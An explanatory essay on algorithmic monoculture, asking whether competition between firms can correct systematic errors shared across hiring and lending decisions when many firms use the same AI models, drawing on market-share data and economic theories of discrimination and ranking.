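# Can market competition correct errors that many firms share by using the same AI models?

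## How one AI error can reach many firms, and why a rival might correct it

Here, a monoculture is a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field planted with one crop. If most employers or lenders screen applicants with one model, and it wrongly marks someone as a poor prospect, that person may get the same wrong result everywhere they apply. Economists have long argued that competition can correct such mistakes in hiring, because a firm can profit by hiring good workers whom everyone else rejects. Its success should in time push its rivals to stop making the mistake. Whether this argument holds for AI models depends on how firms come to share mistakes and on what counts as correcting one.

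### How firms come to share a mistake

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and many firms adapt to their own uses. Well-known examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system to make or guide its decisions, whoever built the system. A vendor often comes between developer and deployer, selling a finished product such as software that scores job applicants. Some vendors build on another company's foundation model, and some train smaller models of their own.

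Suppose a foundation model undervalues people who trained abroad. One vendor builds a résumé scorer on it, another builds a tool that grades recorded interviews, and a bank's staff use it to summarise loan files. The same applicant does badly with all three, even if the firms have never heard of one another. This is a shared error, meaning a systematic mistake about the same people or cases that several deployers make because their models have a common source.

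Firms can share errors without sharing a model. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who studies these systems, distinguishes two forms of monoculture in an interview in Smith's *Q&A* (2026). In the strong form, one algorithm dominates a sector. In the weaker form, which she calls more typical, developers build different algorithms in similar ways from similar data, so the algorithms make similar decisions. In a polyculture, by contrast, decision-makers use different algorithms or judges whose errors are largely independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) compares a market where every firm buys one vendor's ranking of the candidates with one where each firm makes its own private ranking.

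### How concentrated the supply is

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards, publishes an index of its business customers' spending on AI. According to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), 56.8% of those customers paid for some AI product in October 2026. Of all Ramp customers, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and had grown fast over the previous month.

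The shares of Ramp's customers that pay Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% pay any AI company, so at least 28.6% must pay both. (Early in 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* put that overlap at 16%, twice the figure of a year before.) Two AI-paying customers drawn at random therefore have Anthropic or OpenAI in common between 62% and 88% of the time, depending on how the payments overlap. A firm with two suppliers could in principle run a hard case through both models and see whether they agree. But Ramp suggests the overlap may arise because different teams buy different tools, in which case the second model is used for other work and not as a check on the first. Few firms use open-source models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September 2026, puts their use at 6.4% of the businesses that spend on AI, which is probably too high because Ramp counts customers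 of routing platforms that also give access to closed models.

The index, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, doesn't cover free tools, intensity of use, or AI features inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). The last omission matters a lot here because an employer that buys screening software gets its model that way. Ramp's data mostly capture programming, with engineering teams accounting for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. So the index is decent evidence that few companies supply the models, but weak evidence about which models judge applicants.

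The leading supplier of AI models to businesses can change quickly. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* put OpenAI's share of business usage at half at the end of 2023 and 25% in 2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and another venture firm's survey of large companies, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, still put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. Both may be right, since one measures usage and the other spending. By either measure, a few developers supply most of the market, so a customer who switches from one leader to another will still share its new model's mistakes with many other firms.

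The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broad survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others. It found that 63% of the financial firms surveyed ran internal workflows on external foundation models. OpenAI's models were in use at 76% of firms, Google's at 57% and Anthropic's at 35%. In credit risk modelling, 54% had AI at the pilot stage or beyond. These figures don't show that half of lenders judge borrowers with GPT, because classical machine learning remained the most widely adopted technique (75%) and many credit models surely use it.

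The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties supplied a third of firms' AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier, and that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of those that firms named. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has listed concentration among service providers as a key vulnerability. In 2025 it added that dependence on third parties is hard to monitor because data are scarce.

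The market shares of hiring-tool vendors are even harder to establish. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used one vendor, HireVue. The 90% figure, which Smith traces to the World Economic Forum, covers any automated system that filters or ranks applications, including a simple rule that applicants must hold a degree. The HireVue figures are more than three years old and count clients, which may use the tool for a few jobs or for all of them. None of these figures measures any vendor's share of the applications that algorithms screen.

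### Five firms and one applicant

A mistake about an applicant can be random or systematic. For example, a recruiter who rejects a good application after skimming it late on a Friday might approve it on Monday. Language models can also make random mistakes, because they usually choose words partly by chance, so the same résumé can get different scores on two runs. A systematic mistake recurs in every case of the same kind. If a model undervalues foreign training, running it again does not correct the error.

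Either kind can stay inside one firm. A single employer with a systematic prejudice against foreign training does real harm, but the applicant can go next door. The trouble with a shared error is that next door uses the same model. (Random mistakes do not spread like this. If five firms ran one model whose mistakes were pure noise, drawn afresh at each firm, they would err independently in spite of the common model.)

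A qualified person applies to five firms, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the firms' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use one model with a systematic error, the chance is 20%, because the other four firms reject anyone the first one rejects. Out of 100,000 qualified applicants, all five firms would reject about 32 in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

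The number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, and the average applicant still gets one wrong rejection out of five. But when firms share a model, the wrong rejections are concentrated on the same people. Each firm has the same error rate as before, so no firm can tell from its own records which of the two markets it is in.

What counts is the number of independent sources of judgement, and the number of firms has no effect of its own:

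| How the five firms decide | Chance that all five wrongly reject a qualified applicant |
|---|---|
| Each has its own independent method | 0.032% |
| Three share a model, two are independent | 0.8% |
| Four share a model, one is independent | 4% |
| All five share a model | 20% |

A single independent firm cuts the rate of complete exclusion from 20% to 4%, which gives some support to the economists' reply. But even a small overlap in the firms' judgements makes complete exclusion much more common than it would be if all five judged independently. Suppose the five firms in effect make one common judgement in a fraction c of cases and judge independently in the rest. The chance of five wrong rejections is then c × 20% + (1 − c) × 0.032%. If c is only 10%, this is about 2%, some 63 times the independent figure.

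Real markets lie between fully independent errors and fully shared ones. Experimenters can measure how often different language models err together. In the records of one hiring vendor, pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants were rejected from every position more often than independent decisions would produce, but far less often than a single shared model would produce.

### The arbitrage argument

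In the 1950s, the economist Gary Becker made the classic argument that competition can correct discrimination by employers who dislike a group of workers, and the argument also applies to mistakes. In the earlier example, all five firms reject the same 20,000 qualified people. If a sixth firm opens with a screening method that also misses 20% of qualified people but errs independently of the others, it accepts 16,000 of them. These people have no other offers, so they will work for somewhat less than they are worth or, if they want a loan, pay somewhat more interest than their risk warrants. The sixth firm gets the same work for less money, undercuts its competitors and grows. The other five must either find out what they are missing or lose business. Once they start to compete for the same people, wages rise and interest rates fall to the right level, which corrects the mistake and ends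 the sixth firm's advantage. A firm or investor that profits from others' mistakes in this way is an arbitrageur. Arbitrageurs can also bet against whatever a shared model overvalues.

### What "correction" can mean

In this argument, the person the model misjudged gets an offer elsewhere, a rival earns a profit, and the error disappears from the models and the market, all as steps in one process. But any of these outcomes can happen without the others.

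An applicant whom five firms reject may find work at a sixth that urgently needs someone. If that firm pays her what she is worth, nobody has made extra money from the mistake, and the model goes on underrating people like her. Her offer may also be poor. Similarly, a borrower may get a loan at an interest rate five percentage points too high, and whether that counts as correction is partly a matter of taste.

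A firm can profit from a shared error without correcting it. A lender that has learned to find good borrowers among the rejects makes money only while its competitors keep rejecting them, so it has a strong reason to keep its method secret. It may also be too small to correct much of the error. If it has capital for 500 loans and there are 16,000 good borrowers among the rejects, it can make a profit while 15,500 of them still have no loan. An investor who thinks a shared credit model is too generous to certain borrowers can make a large profit by betting against their loans, without lending any money.

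An error can also end without a rival. A developer may retrain the model after an outside audit, or replace it for unrelated reasons and happen to remove the error, though neither helps people who were already rejected. A deployer can also look for its own mistakes, but this is hard because an employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but not how the ones it rejected would have done. In Smith's interview, Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the filter and see how they do, which could let a firm correct its errors without pressure from a competitor.

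### What kinds of evidence there are

Four kinds of evidence bear on the argument, and none covers all three outcomes well. Theory can show when a rival could profit from an error and whether pursuing that profit would remove it. But theory relies on strong simplifications, such as Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of two firms that hire one person each, and it cannot show how often real markets meet its conditions.

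Economists can study whether misjudgement by human decision-makers shrank when competition grew, sometimes over decades. This evidence is a weaker guide to what happens when firms share an AI model. People, even prejudiced ones, do not all make the same judgements, so a rival with a different opinion was probably easier to find than it would be among those firms.

Experiments on language models can measure shared error directly, because the experimenter can choose cases with known answers and count how often several models get the same ones wrong. These experiments usually leave out wages, interest rates and rival firms, so they provide very little evidence about whether competition would correct the errors.

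Records from deployed hiring and credit systems cover real applicants and real money, but they often don't show whether the people rejected would have done the job well or repaid the loan. Someone whom every employer turns down may simply be unsuited to the work. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether pymetrics' scores predict job performance, so their data can show that the same people are rejected everywhere, but not that the rejections were wrong. Credit records are better because a lender learns who repaid, though only among the people it lent to. They can also show whether a competitor made money by lending to people whom other lenders rejected.

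## What economic theory says about discrimination under competition

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Becker treated prejudice as a taste that employers pay to satisfy. Economists now use the term "taste-based discrimination" for treating a group worse because of a dislike that the decision-maker will give up profit to act on. In his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker measures the strength of a prejudice by the income people give up to act on it, and he doubts that a hatred can be very strong if the person won't give up anything for it.

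### Becker's model in numbers

Suppose every worker in an industry produces goods worth 22 an hour, and employers pay members of group A 20 and members of group B 16. Employers who dislike group B act as though each B worker cost them 4 an hour on top of the wage, so the two groups look equally expensive to them. A firm that hires 100 A workers earns 100 × (22 − 20) = 200 an hour. With 100 B workers it would earn 100 × (22 − 16) = 600, so the owner's dislike costs the firm 400 an hour in profit.

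An owner with no such dislike hires 100 B workers and earns the 600. Other unprejudiced owners then enter the industry and have to offer more than 16 to get B workers. Profit falls to 500 at a wage of 17, 400 at 18, and 200 at 20. The bidding stops there because hiring A workers is equally profitable. Wages are now equal, although nobody's opinion of group B has changed, and prejudiced owners can go on hiring only A workers at no cost to themselves.

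Some prejudiced firms may go out of business before that. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, summarises Becker as arguing that competition in the product market would drive discrimination out over the long run. Suppose the unprejudiced firms expand until the price of an hour's output falls from 22 to 19. A prejudiced firm that pays 100 A workers 20 an hour each now loses 100 an hour, while a firm that pays 100 B workers 16 still earns 300 an hour.

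The same wages can arise without any dislike of B workers. If employers mistakenly believe that B workers produce 18 an hour, they will offer 16, to keep the same 2 an hour that they keep on each A worker. An unbiased rival again earns 600 until competitors bid the wage up. But while a prejudiced employer already knows how much B workers produce, a mistaken one can find out by hiring a few and measuring each worker's output, which will be 4 an hour more than it expected.

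### What the result depends on

For competition to close the wage gap, there must be enough unprejudiced firms to employ the whole group. Suppose there are 1,000 B workers and each unprejudiced firm has room for 100. If there are nine such firms, the other 100 B workers must work for prejudiced employers, who take them only at 16. Those workers would move for slightly more than 16, so the nine firms have no reason to pay much more than that, and each earns about 600 an hour. If there are eleven firms, they compete for too few B workers and the wage rises to 20. Real employers differ in how prejudiced they are, so the wage would rise more gradually. Becker makes the general point in his article that even strong average prejudice may do little harm to a small group if some employers have weak prejudices, and more harm as the group grows.

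Competition also will not erode discrimination if substantial barriers keep new firms from entering the market, according to course material from the Open University.

Customer prejudice can also keep competition from closing the wage gap. If customers pay 4 less for the same service from a B worker, that worker brings in only 18 an hour, and an unprejudiced firm that pays 16 earns 2 an hour, the same as on an A worker. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* points out that the market does not discipline customers who are content to pay for their prejudice. Prejudiced co-workers are a smaller obstacle. They may want extra pay to work beside group B, but a firm can avoid this cost by employing only B workers, which leads to segregated workplaces but not necessarily to lower wages.

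Finally, there must be a wage gap that rivals can see and exploit. Becker warns that minimum wages, equal-pay laws and unions can remove it. If every worker must get 20, rejecting a B worker costs a prejudiced employer nothing, and a rival earns 200 from either group. The discrimination then shows up as unemployment. AI screening raises the same problem, because the software usually decides who gets an interview after the employer has set the pay, and a rejected applicant can't offer to work for 16. Even where a gap exists, employers who know how good their B workers are may hide that ability from rivals, which is called the invisibility hypothesis.

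Becker thought competition often softened the effects of prejudice and sometimes eliminated them, a claim later economists have tested. But he also wrote that "discrimination exists, and at times even flourishes, in competitive economies", and gave the position of Black Americans as a clear example. He noted that people in several countries had persuaded their governments to protect them from the "unfair" competition of minorities, which suggests that the competition was having some effect.

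### Beliefs that are correct on average

Employers who aren't prejudiced against any group may still treat groups differently, because they can't see how productive an applicant will be. In statistical discrimination, they judge individuals by beliefs, true or false, about the average of their group. Onuchic (2022) explains in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that such employers care about productivity, and about identity only for what it conveys about productivity.

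Edmund Phelps gave an early version in 1972. An employer who has a test score and knows the group's average can combine them:

estimated productivity = k × score + (1 − k) × group average

Here k, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the test is for that group. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe Phelps as assuming that the available measures are noisier for minority workers. Suppose both groups average 22, but k is 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B. An employer who sees a score of 27 estimates 26 for an A worker and 24 for a B worker. For a score of 17, the estimates are 18 and 20. The noisier test therefore hurts strong B workers and helps weak ones, while the group's average pay still equals its average productivity.

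*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) instead credits Phelps with explaining discrimination by a real difference in group averages. The same formula applies, so if the averages are 22 and 18 and k is 0.5 for both groups, two people who each score 22 get estimates of 22 and 20.

In either case, a rival with the same test and no prejudice makes no extra profit, because employers already pay B workers what they are worth on the available evidence. A rival with a better test can make extra profit even if employers are right about B workers on average, because it can identify individuals they undervalue. In the noisy-test example, a B worker who really produces 27 will score 27 on average, but employers will value her at 24.

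### Beliefs that make themselves true

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that groups can end up unequal even if they start out identical, because how much workers invest in their skills depends on how they expect employers to treat them. Coate and Loury turned this into a model of who gets the better jobs. Each worker first decides whether to pay for training. An employer then sees the worker's group and a test result, but not whether the worker trained, and decides whether to give the worker a demanding, better-paid job. Each job pays both groups the same.

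An illustrative numerical example shows how the trap works. A trained worker clearly passes the test 30% of the time, an untrained worker clearly fails it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Workers' training costs are uniformly distributed between zero and the full value of the better job. An employer loses three times as much from an untrained person in that job as it gains from a trained one, so hiring people with unclear results is worthwhile only if at least 75% of them are trained.

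Employers believe that 80% of group A have trained. If they are right, 56 trained and 4 untrained workers out of every 100 in the group get unclear results. Since 93% of these workers are trained, employers give the job to anyone in group A with an unclear result. Training therefore raises an A worker's chance of the job from 20% to 100%. Training is worthwhile for everyone whose training costs less than 80% of the job's value, so 80% of the group train.

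Employers believe that only 30% of group B have trained. Among 100 B workers, 21 trained and 14 untrained people get unclear results. Only 60% of these 35 people are trained, so employers reject them all. Because employers hire only B workers with a clear pass, training raises a B worker's chance of being hired from zero to 30%, and 30% of the group train. Employers are right about both groups, although the groups started out identical.

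A rival gains nothing by giving the job to B workers with unclear results. If it gave the job to 100 of them, it would gain on 60 and lose three times as much on each of the other 40. Similarly, in the wage example, if a wage of 16 makes training pointless for B workers, a false belief that they produce 18 may become true. The unbiased firm with 100 B workers would then earn 200 an hour, the same as with A workers.

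According to Coate and Loury, workers and employers would both be better off if employers had favorable beliefs about group B and B workers trained accordingly. But no single employer can bring this about, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. In the numerical case, suppose one employer in five gives the job to B workers with unclear results. The share of B workers who train rises from 30% to 40%, but only 70% of those with unclear results are then trained. These employers would lose money on them until about a third of employers did the same, at which point it would be profitable for every employer.

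Coate and Loury conclude that employers must act together or a government must step in, but they show that intervention can also fail. If the law requires employers to give both groups the better job at equal rates, employers who still doubt group B may comply by lowering their standard for its members, which can weaken those workers' reason to train.

Coate and Loury assume that all employers hold the same beliefs, and they acknowledge in a footnote that competition might undo the stereotype if employers began with different ones. This is a strong assumption about human employers, but it fits fairly well when all employers use the same model. The trap also depends on which contracts people can sign. If B workers could post a bond and lose it if they turned out to be untrained, only trained workers would want to post one, and employers could safely hire them.

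### Beliefs that stay false

Economists have paid surprisingly little attention to false beliefs that are not self-fulfilling. Bohren and colleagues reviewed three decades of research on discrimination in ten journals and found that fewer than 7% of the papers allowed for false beliefs. This matters partly because a false belief about a group is easy to confuse with a dislike of it. A wage of 16 for group B could reflect a dislike worth 4 an hour, a belief that is wrong by 4, or any mixture of the two.

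To tell them apart, Bohren and colleagues ran a hiring experiment. Some participants answered questions. Others, acting as employers, looked at 20 profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each person. They offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men. Americans and Indians had actually done equally well on the questions, while women had trailed men by more than the employers expected. When the experimenters told employers the true averages, the employers moved their offers in the direction of the facts. That meant better offers for Americans, but for women the facts pointed to a wider gap.

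This is encouraging, since giving employers accurate information is much easier than waiting for a prejudiced firm to go bankrupt. But accurate information may not always work. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) reports an online experiment in which employers' response to facts about the productivity of Black and White workers depended on their implicit biases. Outside experiments, employers aren't given the true averages, and they get no feedback on the people they rejected. Bohren and colleagues add that even a rational employer may keep a false belief if testing it means hiring people who seem like poor choices.

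### When employers learn from successes and when from failures

*Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) shows that if an employer learns about the people it hires, whether early discrimination fades depends on the kind of news the job produces. In the paper's simplest case, one employer has one job and two candidates, one from each of two groups. The employer thinks the worker from group A is slightly more likely to be highly able, and it learns about a worker only while employing them.

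In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales or scientific research, able workers occasionally produce a visible success. The employer starts with the A worker, and its estimate of the chance that this worker is able falls gradually while no success comes. When it reaches the estimate for the B worker, the employer treats the two alike. If the estimates start at 50% and 49%, and an able worker has one success a year on average, this takes about two weeks without a success. A smaller initial gap gives the A worker a shorter head start, so early discrimination corrects itself.

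Airline pilots, prison guards and surgeons who do routine operations are different, because what shows in these jobs is failure. Each month without a failure raises the employer's estimate of the A worker, so it has no reason to try the B worker unless the A worker fails. As the initial gap shrinks to nothing, the ratio of the B worker's expected lifetime earnings to the A worker's approaches

(1 − p) × λ / (λ + r)

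where p is the chance that the A worker is highly able, λ is the rate at which less able workers fail, and r is the rate at which workers discount future earnings. The B worker gets a chance only if the A worker is less able, hence 1 − p, and the other factor is the cost of waiting for the failure. If p is 50%, less able workers fail once a year on average, and r is 5% a year, the B worker can expect 48% of what the A worker earns. If p is 90%, it is less than 10%, so coming second is worst when most candidates are good.

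In a version of their model with many employers and flexible wages, Bardhi and colleagues find that B workers can't get hired sooner by accepting less, because A workers cut their wages too. B workers wait just as long even if workers can pay employers, up to some limit, for a chance at a job. By the time employers turn to B workers, the A workers who have not failed have a good record and command higher pay. The result holds only when there are more workers than jobs, and the gap between A and B workers grows as jobs become scarcer.

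There is hardly any arbitrage profit here either, because if the two workers are almost equally good, an employer loses almost nothing by starting with the A worker and a rival gains almost nothing by starting with the B worker. Bardhi and colleagues also show that the spiral starts when the groups are identical but the employer wrongly thinks B workers are even slightly worse. So in jobs where only failures show, a shared model's error could do great harm and still be too small for anyone to profit from.

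A loan resembles such a job because a borrower who pays on time gains the lender's trust slowly, while a default is a clear signal. But a lender with enough capital can lend to both borrowers, so the scarcity that the result depends on may be missing. The theory also fits poorly where employers measure output continuously, as in call centres.

Some remedies would cost the employer little. Hiding applicants' group from the employer would equalise their prospects at almost no loss, and even a temporary rule that gives B workers early chances can have lasting effects. The B worker's chance of going first also depends on the form of the screening test. With a pass-or-fail interview, that chance is at most about one in four, however accurate the interview, because the A worker wins every tie. A finely graded score can raise it to nearly a half.

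### Bias between equally good candidates

In *Biased Promotions*, Ferreira, Nikolowa and Pikulina (2025) remove the cost of discrimination altogether. In their model, Blue and Red workers are equally skilled, and firms favour Blue workers only when choosing whom to promote among equally qualified staff. Let n be the number of junior workers per senior job, q the Blue share of them, and β the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. A Blue worker's chance of promotion is then (1 + (1 − q)β)/n and a Red worker's is (1 − qβ)/n. With four juniors per senior job, half of them Blue, and β at 0.4, a Blue worker's chance is 30% and a Red worker's is 20%. Without bias, both would be 25%.

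If the bias is strong enough, two kinds of firm emerge. Large firms pay well, promote only a few of their juniors and hire mostly Blue workers. Small firms pay less but promote everyone, and only Red workers apply to them. The small firms don't remove Red workers' disadvantage, although they hire cheaply from the group that others disfavour, much as arbitrageurs would. Red workers accept the low pay to avoid the biased promotion contests at large firms.

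A stronger bias worsens Red workers' alternatives, so firms can offer everyone less. Once the bias is strong enough, any further increase raises profits or leaves them unchanged. In some of the numerical examples by Ferreira and colleagues, profits are higher than without bias, and even Blue workers are worse off. New firms don't help at that point, because the marginal entrant is another small, inefficient firm.

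A single firm would still rather be unbiased, but it cannot prove to applicants that its promotions are fair. In an earlier version by Ferreira and colleagues, firms can pay to reduce their bias, and one possible outcome is that none does, because the benefit to each depends on how many others do the same. The argument assumes that all firms are equally biased and that nobody can observe the bias. Ferreira and colleagues say that entry by unbiased firms would eliminate the bias if it were visible. An audit that applicants trusted might therefore do more good than additional competitors.

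### Which of these a shared model error resembles

An AI model's errors can have the same effects as dislike of a group. The table sorts the theories by the kind of error a shared model might make, using the wages from Becker's example where they apply.

| The shared error resembles | What a rival gains by hiring from group B | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A taste: group B gets a penalty unrelated to its work | 600 an hour from 100 workers, against 200 from group A | Enough firms that don't apply the penalty |
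| A correct average: B workers really produce 18 on average | Nothing, unless it can judge individuals better | Better information about individuals |
| A false belief: they produce 22 and the model predicts 18 | 600, against 200 | Rivals, accurate averages, or trial hires |
| A false belief that has come true | Nothing | Many employers acting together, or government |
| A slight false belief where only failures show | Almost nothing | Hiding the group, or early chances for B workers |
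| A bias between equally good candidates | No more than other firms earn | Proof that selection is fair |

Model error differs from a taste for discrimination in a way that favours correction. Becker's prejudiced employer gets some satisfaction for the 400 an hour he gives up, while a firm whose software penalises group B loses the same money and gets nothing for it, so it would want to stop if it found out. However, Becker's mechanism relies on employers who don't share the prejudice, and if every firm uses the same model, there may be no firm without the error.

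Most systematic errors in hiring or credit models are probably closer to a false belief, which gives a rival the most to gain. A rival that arrives early finds B workers who produce 22 and cost 16. But if the model has rejected these workers for years, and they have stopped training because no employer seems to want them, a later rival may find workers who produce 18.

A model that is right about a group's average may give employers no reason to change how they treat the group, but it can still be wrong about many individuals. If all employers use the same noisy score, the B worker who produces 27 gets an estimate of 24 everywhere. To spot the mistake, a rival would need a score whose errors differ from those of the shared model, and being free of prejudice would not help.

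## Models of competing firms that can all use the same algorithm

The wage models above assume that employers already have a dislike or a mistaken belief. Kleinberg and Raghavan instead let firms choose how to judge applicants. Their result is a problem for the arbitrage argument because two firms can each have good reason to choose the same algorithm, and no reason to go back, even though they hire worse people in total than they would without it.

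### Two firms and one algorithm

Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judge, such as a recruiter, or an algorithm that one vendor sells to everyone. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a judge, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two judges err independently. The firms hire in random order. The first hires its top-ranked candidate, and the second hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Candidates accept any offer.

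In the paper's example, the algorithm ranks candidate A first and C second, while one firm's judge prefers B. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire A and C. If that firm follows its judge instead, they hire A and B, which is better for the two firms together if B is better than C.

The following numbers are an illustrative case of one of the paper's ways of generating rankings, the Mallows model. In this model, the probability of a ranking falls by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Take three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 a week to whichever firm hires them. If the factor for the judges is 2, a judge gets the whole order right 8 times in 21 and puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. If the factor for the algorithm is 2.2, it puts her first 60% of the time. A firm's average weekly gain is then:

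| | Rival uses its judge | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its judge | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 123.9 each. They would get 124.1 each if both kept their judges, because they would be less likely to miss the best candidate. With two judges, both have to make a mistake about her for neither firm to hire her, which happens 11.6% of the time. With the shared algorithm, one bad list is enough, and neither firm hires her 12.4% of the time, even though the algorithm is more accurate than either judge.

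A firm that goes back to its judge while the others keep the algorithm drops from 123.9 to 122.7 a week, so a rival doesn't profit by differing from the rest. This result depends partly on the model having no wages. In Becker's example, the rival gains because neglected workers are cheap, but in this model everybody costs the same. Because the gap is only 1.2 a week, even slightly lower wages for the people the algorithm undervalues could make the judge the better choice.

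Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap exists for a judge of any accuracy if the rankings have two properties. First, when two independent rankings have different top candidates, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it judges less accurately. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the judges. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own judge because it benefits from an independent ranking. The algorithm is then improved until the other firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, a firm does equally well with the algorithm or a judge if its rival uses the algorithm. But a firm with a judge would do better if its rival also used a judge, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore be better off with judges.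 If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than they would be with judges.

In the three-candidate case, the trap exists only in a narrow range, when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. With a better algorithm than that, both firms do better than they did with judges. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. With three candidates, values spread evenly around zero and normally distributed errors, total value can be about 4% lower than with judges. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. But the losses can be much larger if some hires are worth less than they cost, and the total can even turn from a gain into a loss.

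The two properties don't always hold either. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model of rankings, the second candidate on the shared list is on average exactly as good as the one a firm would choose from a fresh ranking of the remaining candidates, so sharing does no harm. With 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, a firm can even do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

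Firms acting in their own interest also don't always all choose the algorithm. When five firms hire in a known order from six candidates and the algorithm is only slightly better than the judges, the firm that goes first uses the algorithm and the other four use their judges.

### How much the firms can lose

The price of anarchy is the best possible total result divided by the worst total that can arise when each firm pursues its own interest. In the three-candidate case, the firms bring in the most when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its judge, for a combined 250.9 a week. When each pursues its own interest, they bring in 247.8, so the ratio is about 1.01.

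Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that the ratio is never more than 2. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) Their result covers any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private sources of advice. It assumes that no hire has negative value, and that for any two candidates, a source is at least as likely to rank them in the right order as in the wrong one. Nearly all standard ranking models meet the second condition.

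The proof compares the actual market with the best arrangement of tools. In the actual market, the person each firm would hire under the best arrangement has either been hired by a firm earlier in the queue or is still free when the firm's turn comes. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best total, the actual total is at least half of the best, because firms did hire those people. Otherwise, the people still free account for more than half. Each firm whose person is still free could have switched to the tool it uses in the best arrangement and hired that person, or someone higher on the list who is on average at least as good. No firm gains by switching, or it would have done so already. The firms together must therefore already earn at least as much as those switches would bring, which is more than half of the best total.

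The bound is a limited form of the arbitrage argument, because it holds when firms take up any tool that would serve them better. It still allows a large loss. Suppose ten firms choose from 1,024 candidates, of whom one is worth 1, one is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth nothing. One tool always ranks the best candidate first and the others at random. Another always places the two good candidates somewhere in its top ten. If all the firms use the second tool, they hire both good candidates, for a total of 1.8. But each firm does slightly better with the first tool, and when all of them use it the total is only about 1. As the number of firms grows, the ratio between the two totals in such cases approaches 2, so no smaller bound is possible. In this example the best arrangement is also a monoculture, and the loss comes from firms sharing the wrong tool.

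Biased advice weakens the guarantee. If a source can rank a pair in the wrong order up to 1/(1 − δ) times as often as in the right order, the bound becomes

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

This is 2.56 at δ = 0.2, where the wrong order can be 1.25 times as likely, and 5 at δ = 0.5, where it can be twice as likely.

If the bias is unlimited, no single bound on the loss holds for every number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues give a construction whose smallest version has two firms and candidates worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm ranks the candidate worth 2 first and the one worth 0 second, while the firms' judges rank the candidate worth 1 first and the one worth 3 second. With a tiny adjustment to the values, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and hire candidates worth a total of 2, when their judges would have hired candidates worth 4. In larger versions,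 the ratio between these two totals grows in proportion to the number of firms.

The price of anarchy compares a market with the best outcome its available tools allow, so it is little help in detecting a mistake that all those tools make. Suppose ten firms each hire one person from ten foreign-trained candidates worth 100 each and ten local candidates worth 40 each, and every tool on sale ranks the foreign-trained candidates last. Whichever tools the firms choose, they will hire the ten local candidates, for a total of 400. The price of anarchy is 1, a perfect score, even though the firms have missed 600 of a possible 1,000. A bound on the price of anarchy limits the loss from firms failing to use a better tool that is available, but it doesn't show whether anyone will build one.

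### Whether a better-informed rival can enter

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if a shared algorithm's errors are big enough, some firm will find a way to do better. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) When every competitor relies on the same algorithm, a firm can look for information the algorithm lacks and use it to find good candidates the others overlook. On their argument, a monoculture can last only if its algorithm is accurate enough that newcomers can't gain a significant edge with a different one. They cite the bound of 2 in support, but firms in that model choose from a fixed set of tools, while the argument depends on firms creating new ones.

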